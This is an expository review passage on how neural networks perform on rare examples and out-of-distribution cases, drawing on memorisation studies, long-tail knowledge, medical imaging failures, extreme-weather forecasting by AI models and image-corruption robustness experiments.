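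Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real image collections. Retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken millions of runs. They instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, so that about 30% of the networks had never seen any given image. The influence of training image i on test image j is then

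P(right on j, given i in training) − P(right on j, given i left out)

For "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" (2020), Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3, meaning that including the image in training raised the chance of a network labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

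The results for individual images are stronger evidence. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised a network's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%, and overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the overall loss came from the same 888 images.

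Some of this is an artifact of how people collected the photographs. Influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, but these made up less than a fifth of the influences. Most of the other pairs were visually similar images from different sets.

If single examples matter this much, methods that limit memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of example. One such method is differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers, where the same model was 82.7% accurate with this limit and 92.8% accurate without it.

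### How performance depends on frequency

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets of images and captions from the web, and tested 34 models trained on such data. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of a concept's count, so each further gain of the same size required about ten times as many examples. The table gives the average accuracy of two of the models that match images to text.

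| Times the concept appeared | Small model, 3 million training pairs | Large model, 400 million training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 13.9% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 20.2% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3% | 76.7% |

The trend held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. Models scored lower on this test than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for better models. One of the strongest scored 83.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on this test, while a much weaker one scored 20.1% and 3.7%.

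Rare concepts may simply be harder, however. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 to 10,000. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many documents, which suggests that those documents were responsible for the higher accuracy.

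Current models know far more, but frequency still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models, the formula that best fitted the scores was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many publications. It explains 60% of the variation in the scores.

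The best performer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications. Part of that gap comes from the test, because a model can pick the ten papers it recalls best out of 1.2 million but has little choice among 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any model they tested.

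In other tests, recent models also did worse on obscure subjects, but they failed in different ways. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.74–0.88 for factual accuracy on well-known subjects and 0.50–0.63 on obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 39% of the known facts about the most popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular. The proportion of its statements that were correct barely changed, at 79% and 76%, so it mostly left facts out instead of inventing them.

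Developers can avoid much of the problem for facts by letting the model look them up. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the paragraph containing the answer, accuracy no longer fell on questions about rare facts. Ordinary search also helped most on these questions, although it was somewhat less likely to find the right text for them.

### Weak groups behind a good average

Udandarao and Kandpal could measure these effects because they knew which concepts to count, but often nobody has labelled the groups that matter. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of scoring a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition higher than a randomly chosen one without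 it.

A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the average mostly reflected performance on treated patients. A hospital that used the network to find new cases would mostly need it for patients without drains, and an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

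In a second dataset, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases but about a third of the misses. The network found 95.7% of the 29 fractures in the least common location, so rarity alone does not explain the misses. The other causes Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list are inaccurate labels, faint visual signs and misleading cues such as the drain.

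They also tried to find groups the network handles poorly by automatically clustering images by its internal features. This worked fairly well on the chest X-rays: drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in a high-error cluster and 84% in a low-error one. On bone and joint X-rays, it did not separate the known groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting by patient records also misses some failures, because clinical records leave out the properties of the image signal that cause them.

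### Giving rare groups more weight

Developers who know which group each example belongs to can change how much each group counts. In reweighting, they multiply the loss on each example by a weight, often one divided by the group's share of the data. In resampling, they present rare examples more often. To make the 1,000 snow-covered signs count as much as the other 999,000 photographs, they could give each sign a weight of 999 or use it 999 times as often. Both methods have the same average effect on the network, but resampling spreads that effect over many steps, whereas one heavily weighted photograph can cause a large and erratic change. With either method, the network may start reporting stop signs too readily in snow, because training made snow-covered signs seem common.

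Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation, does not need weights chosen in advance. It looks for the network h that has the smallest loss on whichever group it does worst on:

minimise over h: max{L₁(h), L₂(h), …, L_K(h)}

Worst-group training gives more weight to groups whose loss is high. Suppose a change to the network would raise the loss on common signs from 0.10 to 0.15 and lower the loss on snow-covered ones from 2.0 to 1.0. Ordinary training would not make this change, because the average loss would rise from 0.102 to 0.151. Worst-group training would make it, because the largest loss would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. In one test in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training and 56% with worst-group training.

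*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) showed that the method can fail with large networks. A network that has memorised every training example has almost no loss on any group, so the method has almost nothing to improve. The failures appear only on new examples. For instance, a network might memorise three photographs of snow-covered signs and misread a fourth. Giving rare examples more weight doesn't help either, because a loss of zero is still zero when multiplied by 999. Sagawa and colleagues used much stronger regularisation than usual, or stopped training early, so that the network could not fit every example. Accuracy on the worst group then improved by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. This result is in tension with Feldman's argument for memorisation, but his argument was about average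 accuracy over many very small groups, rather than accuracy on the worst of a few groups defined in advance.

Standard worst-group training also needs a group label for every training example. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes methods that need fewer of these labels, including some that concentrate on the hardest examples. By Feldman's reasoning, the hardest examples will include mislabelled photographs as well as useful rare ones. *ProME* (2026) constructs its own training groups but still needs true group labels in the validation data to choose the final model. Even when the groups are known, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a group with many mislabelled examples keeps a high loss, and training may concentrate on fitting the errors.

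The minority group can also change between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the make-up of the smallest group in a dataset of celebrity faces. One method had done well on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% on the altered data.

Unlike the other remedies, targeted collection adds new information. To go from 10 to 100 photographs of a rare kind of example by collecting at random, developers would need a dataset ten times as large. If they can find or stage such examples deliberately, they need only 90 more photographs. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) calculates how to shift the training mix between groups to raise their average accuracy, with each group counted equally, and finds that accuracy on the worst group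 also improves.

| Remedy | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Labels for the rare kinds | The network memorises a few repeated examples |
| Reweighting | Labels for the rare kinds, and a choice of weights | Training loss is already near zero, or a few examples dominate |
| Worst-group training | Usually a group label for every training example | Regularisation is too weak, a group has many wrong labels, or the group changes |
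| Targeted collection | A way to find or stage the rare kind | The kind is too dangerous to record, or nobody has thought of it |

### How many examples, and whether others can stand in

There is no general minimum number of examples. In CIFAR-100, one training image sometimes made a large difference on a similar test image. When Lu and Zhang mixed biographies into web text, their small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with a billion parameters newly learned 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times in a stretch of training. Larger models seem to need fewer examples. In a comparison of only three models, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the two with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed far less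 exposure than the one with a billion to represent relations, such as the one between a country and its currency, in a simple, consistent way.

Counting rare examples alone does not show whether related common examples can make up for missing ones. For facts, they often cannot. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one separately no longer predicted accuracy. For example, a model can be trained on many documents about Dante without learning that he was born in Florence.

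*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested image-text models on combinations of objects that had never appeared together in training. How often each object had appeared separately predicted how well the models did. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that accuracy also depended on how much more or less often two concepts appeared together in training than chance would predict.

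The first row of Udandarao's table also suggests this, since the large model scored 60.4% on concepts with a count of zero. The search was imperfect, so some of those concepts were probably present, but related images may also have helped. A network can learn to handle some image disturbances when only a small share of its training images are augmented with similar ones. A snow-covered stop sign keeps the shape of an ordinary one, so clear stop signs and other snowy signs could both help a network read it. But the meaning of a new scooter-zone sign is a convention, which a network may not be able to learn from photographs of other signs.

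## What happens when extreme events are missing from the training data

The same physical laws govern weak storms and strong ones, so a network might learn enough from weak storms to forecast a strong one. Researchers can test this by removing the strongest storms from the historical record, training a network on the rest and using it to forecast a strong storm. They can also compare the network's forecasts with those of conventional forecasting models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion and do not depend on examples of similar storms.

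### Deleting the strongest storms

FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, described by 20 variables such as wind and pressure. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

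In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet on altered versions of this record. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the data, and tropical cyclones are the storms called hurricanes or typhoons, depending on the ocean. Lower air pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm. The team deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. For a control version, they deleted the same amount at random but kept all the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights.

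The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which the team defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Networks trained on strong storms forecast the fall in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong storms typically forecast that the pressure would stay above 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in their tropical training data when the forecast started, these networks predicted that it would weaken, but the real storm kept intensifying.

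In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken at first and that its central pressure would stay above 980 hPa for five days. Sun and colleagues point out that a forecaster using these networks would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

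Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The altered networks were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of strong storms. The control networks did well on the strong storms, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the problem.

The altered networks' training data still contained pressures below 988 hPa, from deep winter storms outside the tropics. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. In the tropics, wind speed rises sharply as pressure falls, but elsewhere the two are much less closely linked. The combination of readings was therefore missing from the training data, even though each reading was within the range it covered.

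Training on strong storms from one ocean did help the network forecast them in another. Two further versions were trained, one without strong Western Pacific storms and one without strong North Atlantic storms. Each was tested on the ocean whose strong storms had been left out of its training data. Both did much better than the version trained without any strong storms, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the network trained on the full record.

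Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks had learned a basic physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference nearly balances two outward forces:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f × V

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance. The forecast storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. The networks that forecast strong storms well therefore did so without learning this balance, so building it into a network might not make up for the missing examples.

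The experiment covers one network and one kind of storm. The team trained 25 copies of the network, each of which took about a week on four graphics processors. The team expects newer weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but did not test this in the experiment.

### What a small network does beyond its data

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why a model can fit its training data extremely well and still be wrong outside it. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, written (x)₊ = max(0, x). A weighted sum of these units is a chain of straight lines that bends wherever a unit switches on.

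Suppose the right answer is y = x², much as the force of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind speed, and the training examples run from x = 0 to x = 3. One network that fits them well is

f(x) = (x)₊ + 2(x − 1)₊ + 2(x − 2)₊

The network is exactly right at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and never off by more than 0.25 in between. Beyond x = 2, all three units are on, so the network always outputs 5x − 6.

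| x | Right answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (edge of the data) | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 25 | 19 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 |

More units would improve the fit up to 3, but they would not make the network curve upwards forever. A straight line that left the data with the right slope would still reach only 27 at x = 6. If the true relationship levelled off after 3, the network's predictions would be too high instead. A larger network of these units behaves the same way along any straight path away from its data, because it has a finite number of bends. If a classifier's scores keep growing along such a path, its confidence can keep rising too.

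FourCastNet contains other operations, such as rescaling and multiplying its inputs, so its output does not have to continue in a straight line. Its forecasts of strong storms drifted back towards strengths found in its training data. In both cases, behaviour outside the range of the training examples depends largely on the network's design, because the examples do not determine it.

### Dubai's rainfall of April 2024

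On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, as Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data of three AI weather models was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS still forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi forecast about 25 mm.

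*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations for how a model could predict Dubai's heavy rain. In extrapolation, the model infers the heavy rain from weaker storms near Dubai in its training data. In translocation, it applies what it learned from equally strong or stronger storms of the same kind in other places. The training data contained such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some with more rain than Dubai received.

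To test whether GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms or learned from similar storms elsewhere, the team trained it further with rain from the storms outside the Dubai area capped at 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms, the cap should have made no difference. Instead, its rain forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. Its general accuracy hardly changed over 72 test dates.

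This is good evidence that GraphCast used distant storms. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the capped data still included storms that should bring very heavy rain, but labelled them with 30 mm. Even a network capable of extrapolating could have learned from those labels not to predict more than 30 mm. The hurricane experiment is the cleaner test of extrapolation because it deleted the strong storms instead of mislabelling them.

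GraphCast also had trouble with storms within the range of its training data. Sun and colleagues selected five of the rainiest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Rarity is one possible reason, but FuXi's forecasts for Dubai suggest another. FuXi predicted a peak of 44 mm one day ahead, compared with about 25 mm five days ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so something that depends on forecast length must have lowered the five-day peak.

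### Why the best average forecast misses records

That something is probably smoothing. Developers of many weather models train them to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose the possible temperatures two days from now have a mean μ and a variance σ². A forecast of c then has an expected squared error of

σ² + (μ − c)²

which is smallest when c = μ. The network therefore learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Several days ahead, the heaviest rain could fall in many different places, and averaging over them produces a wide area of moderate rain.

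The same effect complicates the largest test of AI models on record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the most detailed single forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study counts a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid cell and time counts separately, so one heatwave could set many records.

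The AI models were mostly better than HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly all forecast lengths, with its largest lead in the shortest forecasts. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

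However, errors can grow like this without any cap. Suppose that, given today's weather, the temperature two days from now follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C. Now look only at the days that turned out to be very hot:

| Days included | Chance of such a day | Average temperature on those days | Shortfall of the 38°C forecast |
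|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 16% | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 0.13% | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) objected to Zhang's interpretation because the shortfall grows steadily even though no single number would have been a better forecast. In the same month, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that HRES and the AI models produce different kinds of forecast. HRES produces one simulation of how the weather might develop, so it keeps its peaks, whereas the AI models predict an average.

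Neither point fully explains why HRES did better. If each HRES forecast were a random draw from the same distribution, the forecasts would also average 38°C on the record days and fall just as short. HRES must have had better information, a tendency towards extremes, or a more favourable test.

There is some evidence for the last of these. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 but judged HRES against the starting states of its own forecasts. When they did use one reference for all the models, it was HRES's starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for two-day forecasts in 2020, judging every model once against ERA5 and once against HRES's starting states. On heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when judged against its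 own starting states. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The case that the AI models do worse than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid much of the smoothing by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. In the example above, about 16% of the forecasts in a good ensemble would be above 40°C, which would warn of a possible record even though the average stayed at 38°C.

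Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on records set in 2022, using a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. On wind records, three of them scored 16–19% better, but the fourth, a small version of a larger model, scored 29% worse.

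The AI ensembles' advantage on heat grew to 55–62% for temperatures far beyond the record, but only 28 observations were that extreme, and some may have come from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble had also predicted such heat about eight times too often, so much of the AI ensembles' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 observations, one of the best AI models, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble. However, that comparison favours the physics-based ensemble, because a score based only on events that happened doesn't penalise false alarms.

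Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2's ensemble. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so the original ensemble's spread was probably too narrow. The gap between the uncorrected physics-based ensemble and the AI models was smaller at weather stations, where the figures were 62–63% and 50–52%.

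These results do not contradict the deletion experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may not be new to a model trained on global data. London broke its heat record in July 2022 with temperatures that would have been ordinary in Baghdad, so a model could have succeeded through translocation, applying what it learned from one region to another. Wessel and colleagues also say their findings do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

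### Cyclones in 2025 and 2026

Tropical cyclones are a harder case, because the most intense ones are rare everywhere. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, it compared the physics-based ensemble with GenCast and FGN, the network design behind WeatherNext 2. It measured how much probability each ensemble placed near the storm's actual position.

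FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that appeared in enough members of each ensemble. Leaving out the other 12 storms does not seem to explain its lead, because across all 53, the storm appeared in an average of 79% of FGN's members, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble.

The AI models did less well at predicting cyclone strength. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated the highest winds at short and medium range, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data may be part of the reason. ERA5 includes cyclones but makes their winds too weak, so the most extreme winds can be missing from the record. Both models were trained on ERA5 before further training on the European Centre's operational data.

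The difference between position and strength fits the deletion experiment, in which networks trained without strong storms still predicted the paths of such storms. The large-scale winds that steer cyclones are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that although Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, it did poorly on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

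Developers can also give a network better data on storm strength. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model trained on global weather and on expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of path, strength and wind structure were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses a 28 km grid, far coarser than those of specialised hurricane models, and DeepMind does not fully understand how it predicts strength so well at that resolution.

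DeepMind's hurricane model also did well in live use. By 6 September 2026, its forecasts of storm paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. The most accurate strength forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

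The European Centre's own AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were worse than assuming the historical average, Local 10 reports. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that is applied after the forecast. In tests on the 2025 storms, it cut the error in strength to about a third of its previous level. The correction did not change the network, so the network's forecasts must already have contained useful information about strength, but on the wrong scale.

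### Making storms that never happened

Another option is to create the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022. They searched for small changes to the weather that would have made it resemble Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines conventional physics equations with a learned component. It can calculate how a small change anywhere in the starting weather would affect the forecast. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the starting weather and leaves the model's weights alone. It minimises

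(forecast − target)² + α × (average squared change to the starting weather) + a penalty for abrupt changes in the first hour

The target is extremely low pressure near the point where Sandy came ashore. A larger α keeps the starting conditions closer to the actual weather.

After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the altered Fiona turned sharply west towards the coast. Its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the same model without the changes and a low of 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure that merged with the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size, none produced a similar storm.

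Reweighting cannot help a network that has no strong storms in its training data, but developers could add synthetic ones. Sun and colleagues consider storms from physics-based models more promising than storms from generative AI, which nobody had yet shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They warn that developers would also have to fit each synthetic storm into realistic global weather. Hakim and Agrawal's method largely avoids that problem because it makes only slight changes to real global weather. They list training data as one possible use for the storms it produces.

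Storms made this way could add rare paths to the training data, such as a hurricane turning west after meeting a trough. They would be much less useful for teaching a network about the strongest winds, because the version of NeuralGCM used for the search has a grid spacing of 2.8 degrees, roughly 300 km at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly between 985 and 990 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930–935 hPa.

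The method also gives no probabilities. The trough in the altered weather was about as cold as the coldest on record nearby for the time of year, which suggests that the storm would be very unlikely. If a developer added thousands of similar storms to the training data, the network might predict westward turns too often. To choose how many to add, the developer would need a separate estimate of how often such storms happen. One possible source is rare-event sampling, which steers physics-based simulations towards extremes while keeping track of their probability.

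## Training on one image disturbance and testing on another

In the hurricane experiment, the deleted storms differed from the remaining ones in several ways. Photographs allow a simpler version of the experiment. A disturbance is any change to an input that leaves the right answer the same, and a computer can add disturbances such as noise or blur to a million photographs at any strength. Researchers can therefore train a network on one disturbance and test it on another.

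### Two kinds of noise

Much later work builds on an experiment by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. They trained several copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, from scratch, each on photographs with a single kind of disturbance. People did the same task in a laboratory. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that limited further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

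The table gives accuracy at a medium strength of each disturbance. There are no human results for salt-and-pepper noise.

| Disturbance | People | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on this disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
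| Salt-and-pepper noise | – | 6.1% | 79.4% |

Every specialist network beat the people on its own disturbance, so neither the design of the network nor the training method prevented it from learning that disturbance. But the networks had trouble with other disturbances. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of each pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, but the network trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, no better than guessing. The network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise.

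The network trained only on images with uniform noise also scored just 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had turned its training images grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding the noise, so its training data included no photographs in colour or at full contrast.

Training on more disturbances did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on all the disturbances except one, and both reached high accuracy on the eight they were trained on. The network trained without uniform noise scored 11.0% on it. The network trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% on it, even though its training included uniform noise.

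A small calculation illustrates how a rule that suits one kind of noise can fail on another. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels all have a true brightness of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. If uniform noise moves each of them by up to 0.35 in either direction, the average of the nine is typically off by only about 0.07. If salt-and-pepper noise turns two of them white, the average becomes

(7 × 0.4 + 2 × 1) / 9 ≈ 0.53

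The median of the nine pixels would be exactly 0.4, but training only on uniform noise would do little to teach a network to use it. ResNet-50 may not have averaged pixels in this way, and its accuracy fell to chance, which is far worse than a brightness error of 0.13 would suggest.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that augmentation alone may be insufficient, because nobody can train on an unlimited number of possible disturbances. Their experiment does not show why some disturbances left out of training might be easier than others.

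### How far a new disturbance is from the old ones

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019, became the standard test of this kind. It applies 15 disturbances at five strengths to held-out ImageNet photographs, including several kinds of noise and blur, simulated weather, and digital effects such as compression. Developers who report scores on it often leave these disturbances out of their training augmentation so that the network is tested on disturbances it hasn't seen.

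Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argued that this precaution is too weak. They trained one network on small images overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which made the images look blurred. It did much better than an ordinary network on motion blur, although its training had included no motion blur.

To measure this kind of similarity, they used the features of a network φ that had trained without any of the alterations in question. For an alteration t, such as a particular shift or a particular blur, they calculated how far it moves an image's features on average:

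f(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a test disturbance is then

d = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where A is a large random sample of the alterations that the scheme produces, c stands for random versions of the test disturbance, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. What counts is the single closest alteration in the sample.

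Suppose the test disturbance lies at (4, 0) in a two-dimensional feature space. Scheme A always produces an alteration at (2, 0), which is 2 from the disturbance. Scheme B produces alterations at (4, 1), (−4, 1), (0, 4) and (0, −2). Their average, (0, 1), is about 4.1 from the disturbance, so B looks worse than A by that measure. But B's closest alteration is 1 away, so the minimal sample distance predicts that B will help more.

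Distance predicted error well for most disturbances. Mintun and colleagues formed every possible subset of nine basic alterations, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gave 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and tested it on the same 15 disturbances applied to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that distance and error ranked the schemes identically. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness was one of the exceptions because it varies too much between ordinary images for the features to represent it well.

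Their mixing test shows why the closest alteration matters more than the average one. They trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which resembles salt-and-pepper noise, and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the error stayed low until that share was almost zero.

How unmodelled a disturbance is therefore depends on its distance from the disturbances used in training. If a new disturbance is close to one of these, the network handles it nearly as well as one it has seen. This distance has to be measured in the network's features, because human perception is a poor guide. The two kinds of noise look similar to people, but ResNet-50 treated them as unrelated. Feature distance is also imperfect, as it placed one new kind of noise far from impulse noise even though the two are conceptually similar and augmentation helped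 with both.

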